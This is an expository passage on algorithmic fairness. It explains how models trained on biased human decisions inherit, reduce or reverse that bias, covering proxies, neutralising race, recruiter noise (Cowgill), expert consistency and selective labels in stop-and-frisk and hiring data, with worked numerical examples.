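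Some of the information about race may come from how hospitals take the images. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings affected models' predictions of race. Adjusting for these settings, without using any data on patients' race, reduced a known tendency of diagnostic models to miss disease in underserved groups. When a proxy has an identifiable source like this, engineers can correct for it directly.

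### Using the attribute in training and neutralising it afterwards

If deleting an attribute turns the other features into proxies for it, the alternative is to leave it in while the model learns. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method with two steps. The first fits a regression with the attribute included:

y ≈ a + b·x + c·g

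Because the regression has g as an input, the penalty ends up in c, which equals −δ if the groups perform equally well given their features. The weights b then reflect only what the features predict among people of the same group. The second step ignores each person's own group and gives everyone the same value of g, usually the population average ḡ:

p = a + b·x + c·ḡ

In the earlier example of a 5-point penalty, an employee from B whose work merited 71 ranked below an employee from A whose work merited 68. If half the workforce belongs to B, the neutralised model takes 2.5 points off everyone's score, so these two employees get 68.5 and 65.5 and are ranked correctly again.

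Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between two algorithms that people often confuse. The "trainer" searches past data for a good scoring rule, and the "screener" is the resulting rule, which scores new applicants. Neutralising means giving the protected attribute to the trainer but withholding it from the screener.

Yang and Dobbie apply the method to their invented defendants. The table below shows the average predicted chances of missing a court date. The last row comes from a second method they propose, which fits the model to white defendants only and then applies it to everyone.

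| Treatment of race | White | Black | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 20% | 80% | 60 |
| Deleted | 32% | 67% | 35 |
| Neutralised | 37% | 64% | 27 |
| Model fitted to white defendants only | 20% | 53% | 33 |

Neutralising removes all of race's contribution as a separate input, as well as its influence through the record. The remaining 27-point gap exists because more of the Black defendants have a record. The gap would close only if the features gave both groups the same average score.

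Even the penalty disappears completely only if it is a fixed number of points that doesn't depend on the other features. Suppose supervisors take 20 points off members of B who have a certificate and nothing off anyone else, and half of all certificate holders belong to B. If a flexible model learns this pattern and then averages over the two groups, it takes 10 points off every certificate holder. This undervalues the certificate, and B still loses out if its members are more likely than others to have one.

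Fitting the model to white defendants only would avoid this if their labels are accurate. Yang and Dobbie suggest it for cases where arrest records are more reliable for white people. But if police arrest Black people more readily, the same arrest record reflects less offending by a Black defendant than by a white one, and a weight learned from white defendants will overstate the Black defendant's risk.

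Treating equal features equally cannot correct for bias in the features themselves. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, the screener needs to know an applicant's race to correct for it, and neutralising withholds that information.

Neutralising can also erase real differences between groups. The coefficient c combines the penalty with any real difference that the features do not capture, and the data are not enough to separate the two. If the labels are accurate, neutralising makes the predictions less accurate.

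The usual alternative is to delete every input that correlates with race, which would have left no inputs in Yang and Dobbie's study. They studied 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which courts had released Black and white men before trial. Their inputs resembled those of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool whose designers deliberately left out race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Every input still correlated with race. For example, Black defendants averaged 2.29 earlier misdemeanour convictions, against 1.09 for white defendants, and 1.89 earlier failures to appear in court, against 0.86.

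In a sample this large, even a trivial correlation is statistically significant, so the finding does not show that every input is a strong proxy. But a rule against all correlated inputs would leave nothing to build a model from. Both of Yang and Dobbie's methods keep the inputs, and both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants a court would detain if it followed the scores, compared with commonly used algorithms.

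### Why the law may forbid it

Neutralising requires the engineer to collect data on race and use it in training. In the United States, this may conflict with the anti-discrimination rules it is meant to serve. Courts generally apply "strict scrutiny", their most demanding standard of review, when a government classifies people by race, and civil rights statutes restrict the use of protected characteristics in employment and lending. Yang and Dobbie knew of no one who used either of their methods in practice, and they attribute this to a widespread belief that the law bans any use of race in algorithms.

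They argue that this belief misreads the principle behind the law, which is that people should not be treated differently because of their race. A neutralised model gives the same score to two people who differ only in race, whereas a model that omits race is still influenced by it through proxies. They also point out that courts have not applied strict scrutiny to every official use of racial data. For example, a federal court upheld the census questions about race.

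Prince and Schwarcz (2020) list the method among the possible remedies for proxy discrimination, but are more hesitant about its legal status. They think it does in a real sense discriminate explicitly by group, in order to stop that discrimination from reaching individuals. They expect proxies to become a bigger problem as models improve and datasets grow. Their other suggestions include requiring firms to collect and disclose data on the protected groups their decisions affect, and allowing only approved grounds for distinguishing between people.

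In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in a case brought by Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA). *Proxy Discrimination After SFFA* (2025) notes that a university may still value the courage an applicant gained by overcoming discrimination, because the reason for admission is then courage, not race. But a university could also cite courage while actually selecting by race. The same feature can therefore be a legitimate qualification or a proxy, depending on why the decision-maker uses it. The case was about admissions officers, so it did not settle whether a developer may use race in training a model to keep race from affecting its scores.

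### The case against using every available feature

An organisation that can't record the protected attribute, or may not use it, can still choose which other features to include. Adding a feature can never lower the R² between the features and group membership, so each addition either increases the surviving penalty or leaves it unchanged. But the feature may also help predict the true outcome.

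Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give an exact expression for this trade-off. Let z be the feature in question and x the others. Adding z to a model trained on a biased label changes its mean squared error on the true outcome by

(variance that z adds to the predictions) − 2 × (covariance of the new predictions with y*)

where both terms compare people who are alike on x. The first term is never negative. The second reduces the error only if the new predictions move in the same direction as the true outcome. If they move the opposite way, as in the earlier neighbourhood example, adding z always makes the predictions worse.

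A feature z can also make predictions worse when the label and the true outcome both rise with it, if the label exaggerates the rise more than twofold. Suppose that, among people with the same x, a one-unit increase in z goes with an increase of c in the label and b in the true outcome, both positive. For a linear model, the expression becomes c(c − 2b) times the variance of z, which is positive, meaning the predictions get worse, whenever c is more than twice b.

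The same applies to group membership itself. Suppose B's true performance is 3 points behind A's, the groups are equal in size, and supervisors take another 5 points off B's ratings. A model with group as an input predicts A correctly and puts B 5 points too low, for a mean squared error of 12.5. A model with no information about group puts A 4 points too low and B 1 point too low, for an error of 8.5. The second model is more accurate even though it misses a real difference between the groups. If supervisors took off only 2 points, the model with group as an input would be more accurate (2.0 against 3.25).

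Nobody can apply this test from the recorded data alone, because b depends on the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise caution with features that have no direct bearing on the risk, which tend to add little accuracy and may widen disparities. For neighbourhood, they cite two studies in which the label reflected enforcement as well as behaviour. In Seattle, the geographic concentration of police led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. In the other study, the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after researchers adjusted for actual speeding, which they estimated from mobile phone movements.

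Neutralising race does not fully solve this problem. Heavy policing adds arrests to the records of residents of all races, so a model that uses neighbourhood as an input would still overestimate the risk of people in heavily policed areas. Developers who can't measure true outcomes can simulate them under a range of assumptions, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did for offending, and check whether they would still include a feature under each plausible assumption.

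## How learning from inconsistent human decisions can reduce bias

In the examples so far, every supervisor took the same number of points off everyone in group B. Real decision-makers differ from one another, and the same person may judge the same case differently on another day. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence of both. People disagree when they sentence offenders, appraise property, evaluate employees and review conference papers. When pathologists assessed the same biopsy sample twice, the correlation between their two assessments was only 0.61. A model trained on such decisions can end up less biased than many of the people who made them, or more biased than any of them.

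### What averaging removes

Suppose supervisors take different amounts off the ratings of people in B. Supervisor i's rating of an employee is

y = y* − (δ + uᵢ)·g + e

where δ is the average penalty across supervisors, uᵢ is the difference between supervisor i's own penalty and that average, and e is random variation from one rating to the next. The average δ acts as shared bias, and uᵢ is idiosyncratic bias. If the firm assigns employees to supervisors at random, and the model has no record of who gave each rating, both uᵢ and e average out to zero over many ratings. The model keeps δ and loses the rest.

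For example, suppose half the supervisors take 10 points off employees in group B and the other half take off none. The model takes 5 points off everyone in B. Employees with harsh supervisors gain 5 points and employees with fair ones lose 5, so the average penalty stays the same. But the mean squared error for group B falls from 50 (the average of 10² and 0²) to 25.

Averaging removes much less if the supervisors' biases resemble each other. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for a panel of k evaluators. Any bias that all evaluators everywhere hold passes through untouched. The part that varies between evaluators has a variance of σ² for one person, and for the panel's average it becomes

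σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

where ρ is the correlation between the biases of people on the same panel. If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. Otherwise it never falls below ρσ². Twelve evaluators whose similar training gives them a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their random errors still cancel out, to 0.29 of one person's, so their average looks precise while remaining almost as biased as a single member's judgment. The same arithmetic applies to a model that pools a dozen recruiters' decisions about similar applicants, if one manager coached all twelve.

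### How a cut-off turns averages into votes

Averaging the recorded decisions preserves the gap between groups, but the gap can shrink when the firm turns the averages into yes-or-no decisions.

Suppose ten recruiters split a firm's applications equally and at random. All ten accept every qualified man, but three of them reject every qualified woman. In the records, 100% of qualified men and 70% of qualified women have the label "accepted". A well-fitted model with sex among its inputs gives these groups scores of 1.0 and 0.7. If the firm accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, it accepts all the qualified women, and the 30-point gap disappears. If seven of the ten recruiters reject qualified women instead, the women's score is 0.3. The same cut-off then rejects all of them, which widens the gap from 70 points to 100.

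The cut-off works like a majority vote among the recruiters, overruling a fair minority as well as a biased one. The recruiters don't need to disagree with each other for this to happen. If each of the ten rejected a random 30% of qualified women, the records would look the same, and so would the model.

The result depends on the firm's selection rule as well as on the recruiters. With three biased recruiters, qualified men score 1.0 and qualified women score 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.8 would exclude every woman. A fixed number of places might have the same effect. If 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply for 100 jobs, and the firm hires the highest scorers, every job goes to a man.

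Deleting sex from the inputs changes the result again. With seven biased recruiters and equal numbers of qualified men and women, the average label among qualified applicants is 65%, so a model that can't infer sex from the remaining features accepts everyone who is qualified. If those features act as proxies for sex, a qualified applicant's score is 1 − 0.7s, where s is the share of women among qualified people with the same features, and it falls below 0.5 once s exceeds about 71%. The firm then accepts women whose résumés resemble men's and rejects the other women, along with the few men whose résumés resemble theirs.

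Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the voting effect in chess, where errors are easy to measure. In *Transcendence*, they trained models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They prove that pure imitation can't beat the best player in the data, assuming every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. A model that chooses each move as often as the players did earns the average of their results, which can't exceed the best player's result. But a model that always plays its most likely move is in effect taking a vote among the players, and it can beat every one of them if they make different mistakes.

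In the experiment, a model trained only on players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500 when it nearly always chose its most likely move, as did a model trained on players rated up to 1300. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data. A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), states that this kind of improvement requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated. If most players fall for the same trap, the model will fall for it every time.

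### Cowgill's model of biased and noisy recruiters

In the example of the ten recruiters, the label recorded only their decision. Many hiring records also reflect how the applicant performed afterwards, which can correct a bias that most recruiters hold. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, works out when this happens.

A recruiter can interview one of two candidates. The type 1 candidate has a probability p₁ of passing the interview, and the type 0 candidate has a lower probability, p₀. The recruiter earns a reward r if the chosen candidate passes, but also gets a private benefit b from choosing type 0, which represents prejudice. A random shock η, perhaps from the weather or a sports result, shifts the recruiter's preference on the day. The recruiter picks type 1 if

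r·p₁ + η > r·p₀ + b

and q is the probability that this happens. Cowgill studies cases where q is at most one half, so the recruiter usually makes the wrong choice.

Let p₁ be 0.6 and p₀ be 0.3, with a reward of 10 and a prejudice worth 5. Choosing type 1 raises the expected reward by 3, which is 2 less than the prejudice, so the recruiter makes the right choice only when the shock is above 2. If the shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, this happens about 25% of the time. With the same prejudice but a standard deviation of 8, it happens about 40% of the time.

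The firm records a 1 for each candidate who got an interview and passed it, and a 0 for everyone else. It doesn't record whom the recruiters interviewed. An engineer who trains a model on these labels gets an average of q·p₁ for type 1 and (1 − q)·p₀ for type 0. The model then always selects the type with the higher score. It makes the right choice if q·p₁ > (1 − q)·p₀, which is the same as

q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

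In this example the threshold is one third. The table shows what happens on either side of it.

| Recruiters pick type 1 | Score for type 1 | Score for type 0 | Model picks | Pass rate under recruiters | Pass rate under model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.30 | Type 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 25% of the time | 0.15 | 0.225 | Type 0 | 37.5% | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 0.24 | 0.18 | Type 1 | 42% | 60% |
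| 50% of the time | 0.30 | 0.15 | Type 1 | 45% | 60% |

When recruiters are biased but consistent, the model copies them exactly. A little noise in their decisions makes the model worse than the recruiters. At 25% noise, the recruiters' occasional lapses give some type 1 candidates a chance, but the model removes those lapses without having learned enough from them. At 40% noise, there is enough evidence of type 1 candidates' ability to outweigh the shortage of interviews, so the model reverses the recruiters' usual choice.

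Even then, the model underestimates how much better type 1 is. Its scores of 0.24 and 0.18 have a ratio of 1.33, while the true ratio is 2. The two ratios match only when q is one half, meaning that the recruiters choose at random. Cowgill considers this extremely unlikely, since firms hire recruiters to do better than chance. He therefore expects such models to reduce bias without eliminating it.

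The remaining error matters when the choice is closer. If type 0 candidates passed 45% of the time, the threshold would rise to 43%, and a model trained on the decisions of recruiters who chose type 1 in 40% of cases would no longer make the right choice. Cowgill concludes that a little noise is enough to correct large biases, which is true of biases that hide a large difference in ability. But a stronger prejudice b lowers q, so it takes more noise to reach the same threshold.

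His model assumes that the candidates who face prejudice are the better ones, and in that case the mechanism can help them. If the two types are equally good, the threshold is exactly one half, so even a slight overall preference for type 0 leads the model to choose type 0 every time.

The correction weakens further if interviewers are biased and fail some type 1 candidates who deserve to pass. With q at 40%, the model goes back to choosing type 0 once interviewers fail a quarter of these deserving candidates. If they fail more than half, the model can't learn to make the right choice even from recruiters who choose at random.

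An engineer can't tell which models will improve hiring by checking how closely they match past decisions. At q = 25%, the model agrees with the recruiters in 75% of cases but makes hiring worse, while at q = 40% it agrees in only 40% of cases and makes hiring much better. Cowgill also warns against assuming that experts provide the best training data. Experts tend to be more consistent, so if they share a bias, their decisions give a model little variation to learn from.

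The argument holds only if the noise is random. If recruiters depart from their usual choice because they notice something useful that isn't in the files, the type 1 candidates they interview are not typical, and the scores no longer mean the same thing. Cowgill also doubts that there is always enough noise. Recruiters may be inconsistent about college grades or subjects but so consistent about race or gender that a model can't unlearn the bias.

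If the firm did record who got an interview, an engineer could train a model only on those people and estimate p₁ and p₀ directly. But this raises the problem of selective labels and can lead to bias reversal, where the model favours the group that recruiters held to a higher standard.

### A field experiment in hiring

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a test of such a model at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained the model on several hundred thousand résumés from the previous four years. The label was whether the applicant had received an offer, which depended on both the screeners' decision to interview and the interviewers' verdict. The inputs covered education, work history, listed skills and the words in the résumé, but generally not names or demographic details. The model's developers did not try to correct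 for past bias.

The model scored about 40,000 new applicants over roughly a year. It estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of getting an offer. These applicants were randomly assigned, with equal odds, either to get an interview automatically or to go through the usual human screening. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment, and the database showed the automatic choices as if a screener had made them.

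Human screeners chose about 50% of the candidates in the control group for interview. Automatic interviews in the treatment group added about 30% whom the screeners would have rejected, and the other 20% had withdrawn. Cowgill cannot tell which candidates in the treatment group the screeners would have rejected, so he divides the extra offers in that group by the extra interviews. If each group had 400 people, there would be 120 extra interviews, and the 37% pass rate he reports for these extra candidates would mean about 44 extra offers.

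Candidates chosen only by the model were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and get an offer than candidates chosen by both the model and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and 12% less likely to show signs of having a competing one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by how much code they added and deleted. The model's advantage in interviews remained when Cowgill limited the model to the same number of interviews as the screeners, so the advantage did not come from interviewing more people.

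The model increased hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without referrals or previous work experience. Interviewers rated the candidates it chose higher on leadership and cultural fit, and about the same on general aptitude. This is surprising because people often expect humans to judge leadership and cultural fit better than software. Cowgill's explanation is that screeners' judgments of such qualities are both biased and noisy, and his theory predicts the largest gains under those conditions.

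The experiment is good evidence that a model trained on biased decisions can make better and more inclusive choices than the people who made those decisions, but weaker evidence that noise is the reason. Cowgill states that the strongest effects came from candidates whom screeners had usually rejected but had judged inconsistently. This fits the theory, but his draft's section on the role of noise is still empty. The company's hiring rules may also have helped. It made an offer to everyone who passed, so candidates did not compete for a fixed number of jobs, and a cut-off of 10% is much easier to meet than one of 50%. A firm that interviewed only the top 50 scorers could have had a very different result.

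Screeners agreed with 85% of the model's choices when they knew what it had chosen, compared with 60% when they judged the same kind of candidate independently. Once Cowgill took the model's score into account, the screeners' own ratings did not improve predictions of who would pass.

### Why a model's weights do not show its effect on a group

People who check an algorithm for bias often look at its weights, the numbers that determine how much each feature raises or lowers a score. Cowgill argues that the weights can be highly misleading about whom the algorithm helps, because its effect on a group also depends on how the group would fare without it.

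In the two-candidate example, the weight on being type 1 is the difference between the two scores. At q = 40%, this small weight of 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06 raises type 1's chance of selection from 40% to 100%. At q = 25%, the weight is −0.075, and type 1's chance falls from 25% to zero.

With more features, a model's weight on a trait can have the opposite sign from the effect of using the model on applicants with that trait. Suppose recruiters interview 30% of applicants with work experience and 5% of those without it. A model with a negative weight on inexperience interviews 25% of the experienced applicants and 12% of the inexperienced ones. The model penalizes inexperience, but replacing the recruiters with it more than doubles inexperienced applicants' chance of an interview. Cowgill reports that the weights and effects often differed in sign in his experiment.

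The same reasoning applies to Amazon's abandoned résumé software, which penalized the word "women's." The penalty is evidence that the models treated similar résumés differently. But nobody published a comparison of the models with Amazon's recruiters, so we don't know whether women would have done worse under the models.

### Other comparisons between models and people

Such comparisons are rare. In his 2019 paper, Cowgill cites three clean ones (one on judges, one on company directors and his own experiment), and all three found that the algorithm reduced bias. Three studies are too few to establish how often this happens, and researchers may be more likely to get access to organisations whose algorithms work well.

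*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tests a model for known human biases instead of comparing it with the people whose decisions it learned from. The study collected 41,500 responses from Jev, a model for fast, structured decisions. Jev mostly avoided the choices typical of several well-known human biases, and in a pricing test its answers differed only slightly between ethnic groups and between men and women. But irrelevant numbers and the order of the options affected its judgments. The study can't show whether averaging over many people's decisions produced the good results, because it doesn't measure how biased those people were.

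*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) is more pessimistic, and argues that models don't merely mirror their data. It gives the example of language models preferring text written by language models to text written by people, a bias that is unlikely to come from the training data. If it doesn't come from the data, averaging out differences between human judgments can't remove it. A model could therefore lose some of its trainers' prejudices and still make decisions shaped by biases that didn't come from them.

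### When one person's bias looks like a consensus

Averaging also requires several people to have judged similar cases. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) simulates what happens when this condition fails. It uses real vital signs from emergency patients and 20 simulated experts who decide which patients need priority. The simulation defines patients as needing priority if they were later admitted to hospital, were over 65 or reported severe pain. The experts are biased against women to varying degrees.

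Three of the five models the researchers compared are relevant here. One learned from the experts' decisions, another from hospital admissions, which miss some of the patients who need priority, and the third from labels that combined the two. To create the combined labels, the researchers first found cases where a model could predict the experts' decision with at least 95% confidence. They then calculated how much each prediction would shift if one expert's cases counted slightly more, and set aside the cases where a few experts had most of the influence. They labeled the remaining cases with the experts' decision and all others with hospital admission.

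The table gives the AUC of these three models. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who needs priority above a randomly chosen patient who doesn't.

| Bias among the experts | Expert decisions | Hospital admission | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away all women | 0.669 | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.612 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
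| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.615 | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All experts turn away all women | 0.544 | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The model trained on expert decisions did best when only half the experts were biased and worst when all of them turned away every woman, as the averaging argument predicts. In the third row, only one expert in 20 is prejudiced, but that person supplies nearly all the evidence about women, so the model does about as badly as when all 20 share a strong bias. This could happen in a firm where one recruiter handles all the applications from a particular college or region.

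AUC measures ranking, so these results don't include any benefit from choosing a cut-off. If half the experts turn away all women, a woman who clearly needs priority scores about 0.5, while a man with the same needs scores close to 1. She ranks below him whatever cut-off the hospital chooses.

The combined labels prevented most of this damage in the first three cases, because the method uses expert decisions only where many experts agree. Rejecting 80% of women who need priority is a severe shared bias, but it falls short of the 95% the method requires. In the fourth case every expert agreed, so the method treated their prejudice as expertise, and the AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.602. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that, as with biased ratings, the data alone can't reveal this mistake.

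Even in the first three cases, the combined labels helped women less than they helped men. Compared with training on hospital admissions, using the combined labels lowered women's selection rate relative to men's by 10, 19 and 21 percentage points. This is probably because the experts agreed about men who were elderly or in severe pain but not about women with the same needs. The model therefore learned to recognise those needs in men, but for women it had to rely on hospital admissions, which often miss such needs.

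### Measuring inconsistency before training a model

An organisation can find out how consistent its decision-makers are before it builds a model. Cowgill recommends a "noise audit", in which several people independently judge the same cases. To predict what a model would learn, the organisation needs to compare the results by group. It could give ten recruiters the same 50 files from qualified women and 50 from equally qualified men, and count how many recruiters accept each one. If most of the women's files get seven acceptances out of ten, a model with a 50% cut-off will probably accept them, but if most get three, it will probably reject them.

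The audit should use files that the recruiters would normally handle, and the organisation should check who made the decisions in its historical records. Ten recruiters may disagree in the audit, but this won't help the model if only one of them judged most of the women in the training data. If all ten reject the same qualified women, the audit will find that they are perfectly consistent, but consistency alone doesn't show that they are right.

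## When outcomes are known only for the people who were selected

In Cowgill's model of hiring, the firm labels candidates its recruiters passed over as 0, the same as candidates who failed the interview. An engineer who finds this crude can leave out the passed-over candidates and train only on people whose results the firm saw. Such data have selective labels, meaning the outcome is known only for people an earlier decision-maker selected. A bank learns who repays only among the people it lent to, and a court learns who misses a hearing only among the defendants it released.

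The earlier decision-maker therefore also chose who is in the training data. Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on a prejudiced person's selections can reverse the prejudice instead of inheriting it. Under certain conditions, the more biased the decision-maker was against a group, the more the model favours that group. They call this bias reversal.

### How biased searches make a group look safer

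Their main example is police who stop pedestrians and search some of them for contraband. Before each search, the officer sees facts that go into the records, such as the person's age and the time and place of the stop. The officer also sees behaviour that the records leave out. The officer gains 1 from finding contraband and loses c on every search. A prejudiced officer gets an extra benefit τ from searching a Black pedestrian. The officer therefore searches white pedestrians whose chance of carrying contraband is at least c, and Black pedestrians whose chance is at least c − τ.

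Suppose a thousand white and a thousand Black pedestrians all have identical records. Each group divides into four equal classes based on unrecorded behaviour, and the chances of carrying contraband in these classes are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The average is 25% in both groups. If c is 32%, officers search only the white pedestrians in the top class and find contraband on 40% of them. Officers with a bias of 10 points search Black pedestrians in the top two classes and find contraband on 35%. A model trained on these searches has only the records and results as data, so it gives white pedestrians a risk of 40% and Black pedestrians a risk of 35%.

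The general proof follows the same steps. Let m be the average chance of carrying contraband among people with the same race and records, and let u be the amount by which a person's behaviour raises or lowers that chance. With g equal to 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones, the officer searches when

m + u ≥ c − τ·g

or equivalently when

u ≥ c − τ·g − m

The model can't see u. It learns the average result among the people searched, which is

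m + (average u among those searched)

A larger τ lowers the bar for Black pedestrians. Those who newly clear it have a lower u than everyone officers were already searching, so the average u and the model's estimate both fall or stay the same. The bar for white pedestrians doesn't contain τ, so their estimate doesn't change.

Because officers search people who behave suspiciously, the model overestimates the risk of pedestrians in general. Officers' bias against Black pedestrians reduces this error for that group. In the extreme case, officers search every Black pedestrian, and the model learns the group's true risk of 25% while still estimating 40% for white pedestrians.

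### The same searches with three different labels

Whether the model reverses or inherits the officers' bias depends on what the engineer trains it to predict. The engineer could train it on everyone the police stopped and use the decision to search as the label, instead of the result of the search. A third option combines the two by labeling people 1 if officers searched them and found contraband, and everyone else 0. The table shows the score each model would give the Black pedestrians in the example. White pedestrians always get the scores in the first row.

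| Officers' bias (points) | Contraband, among people searched | Searched | Searched and found carrying contraband |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 35% | 50% | 17.5% |
| 20 | 30% | 75% | 22.5% |
| 30 | 25% | 100% | 25% |

Scores in the first column of results fall as officers become more biased, while those in the other two rise. Rambachan and Roth prove that these directions hold generally. In the first case, prejudice affects who is in the data, but every label accurately records whether the person had contraband. In the other two cases, everyone is in the data, and prejudice changes the labels.

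All three choices occur in practice. Developers of hiring software commonly train it to predict recruiters' decisions. Some medical models use the combined label, treating untested patients as if they didn't have the disease. Filling in those missing results with zeros is enough to turn a model that reverses bias into one that inherits it, though an engineer might see it as routine data cleaning.

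### When prejudice leaves fewer records

Biased police officers create extra records of the group they dislike, while biased employers and lenders create fewer because they turn members of that group away. Bias reversal still occurs, because members of the group have to be better than other applicants to be hired or get a loan.

Suppose applicants with identical files differ in how they come across in person, and a manager can tell from this whether each one has a 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% chance of doing the job well. Each of these chances applies to a quarter of the white applicants and a quarter of the Black applicants. The manager hires white applicants with at least a 55% chance and Black applicants with at least a 65% chance. As a result, 65% of the white employees and 70% of the Black employees do well. A model trained on their performance will rate new Black applicants above white applicants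 with the same file, although the average chance among all applicants is 55% in both groups.

This model overrates Black applicants by 15 points and white applicants by 10, so it favours Black applicants and is less accurate about them. A model can therefore favour a group more as its estimates for that group get worse. In the police example, by contrast, bias made the scores of Black pedestrians more accurate.

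Conversely, if a college has deliberately set a lower admissions bar for one group, a model trained on admitted students' grades will rate that group's applicants lower than it would have if the college had used the same bar for everyone.

### Without race as an input

These results are for a model that has race as an input. If the other features identify race perfectly, the model reverses the bias just as much without that input. The proxy features then give the group an advantage, whereas they usually pass on a penalty.

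If the features identify race only imperfectly, the effect can favor either group. Rambachan and Roth give an example with a single feature, which nearly all white people have and nearly all Black people lack. Suppose the extra searches by biased officers fall on the few Black people who have the feature. These searches lower the predicted risk of everyone with the feature. Most of those people are white, so white people's average score falls by more than Black people's.

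### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested the theorem on records from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, which cover more than 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They kept only searches of Black and non-Hispanic white pedestrians, for which the result is known, and split these searches at random into two parts.

On the first part, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted whether officers would find contraband. Its inputs included race, age, gender, build, the time and place of the stop, and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". The stated reason represented the unrecorded behaviour.

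They then used the regression to create biased data from the second part, treating searches of people whose predicted risk was below a threshold as if those searches had never taken place. To simulate more biased officers, they lowered the threshold for Black pedestrians relative to the one for white pedestrians. Half of the searches always remained, but the share involving Black pedestrians ranged from 80% to 95%. For each level of bias, they trained new models that did not use the officer's stated reason and counted how many Black pedestrians fell in the riskier half of the scores.

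As the bias increased, this number fell when the models predicted contraband among the people still searched, but rose when they predicted whether someone would be searched, or whether someone would be both searched and found with contraband.

The bias in this simulation is artificial, so the results don't measure how prejudiced New York's officers were. The simulation is useful mainly because it shows that the reversal still occurs with a limited amount of real data and an ordinary regression, whereas the theorem assumes a perfectly fitted model. It also builds in the theorem's most important condition, that officers act on useful information the model doesn't have.

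### What the theorem doesn't show

The theorem compares a model trained on data from biased officers with one trained on data from less biased officers. It doesn't compare a model with the officers themselves. Replacing officers with a bias-reversing model can leave the group they were biased against worse off.

In the example, officers with a bias of 10 points search half of the Black pedestrians and a quarter of the white ones. The model trained on their searches gives Black pedestrians a score of 35% and white pedestrians a score of 40%. If police then search everyone who scores at least 32%, the threshold unbiased officers would use, they will search every pedestrian of both races. If the model is instead trained on searches by officers with a bias of 20 points, Black pedestrians score 30%, so police using the same threshold would search all the white pedestrians and none of the Black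 ones.

Neither outcome is fair, since the groups are equally likely to carry contraband. Rambachan and Roth claim that if a model trained on data from biased officers is unfair to Black people, one trained on data from unbiased officers would be even more unfair to them. They don't claim that bias reversal makes a model fair.

They also assume that the recorded outcome is accurate. If officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore evidence on white ones, the labels are biased, and a model will learn that bias too. The decision-maker in their theory is prejudiced but judges risk correctly, or at least makes only random errors. A decision-maker who relies on false stereotypes, or who finds it harder to judge members of one group, might produce different results.

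The distinction between the two comparisons also resolves an apparent conflict with Cowgill, who found that noisy decisions can lead to a less biased model. His label combines selection and success, which is one of the two labels from which a model inherits bias, according to the theorem. His two-candidate example shows that both results are right. Noisy recruiters with a prejudice worth 5 chose the better candidate, type 1, about 40% of the time, and the model gave type 1 a score of 0.24. If the noise stays the same but the prejudice rises to about 8.4, they choose type 1 only 25% of the time, and the score falls to 0.15. More prejudice among the recruiters lowers the model's score for type 1, as Rambachan and Roth predict. But the model trained on the less prejudiced recruiters still chooses type 1 every time, so it is less biased than they are.

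The two theories also differ in what the decision-maker knows. Cowgill's recruiters have no useful information beyond what is in the files. If so, u is zero for everyone, and a model trained only on interviewed candidates learns the true pass rates, however prejudiced the recruiters were. The model neither inherits their bias nor reverses it, as long as they interviewed enough candidates of both types.

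The label that reverses bias isn't always the more profitable one for a firm. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) considers a firm that screens applicants from a disadvantaged group with a model trained on someone else's prejudiced decisions. The firm can use a model that predicts whether accepted applicants were qualified, or one that predicts whether the decision-maker accepted them. Jin proves that the two are equally profitable at a single level of prejudice. Below that level, the firm earns more with the first model, which reverses bias, and above it, with the second, which inherits bias. This fits the hiring example, in which a stricter bar led the model to overrate Black applicants by more. When the past decisions were very prejudiced, the accepted applicants are exceptional, and a firm that expects everyone to be like them will hire too many people who aren't.

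### Testing on the selected

Selective labels make it hard to check any of this on real data. A bank that tests a model on past borrowers can't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent a lending model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

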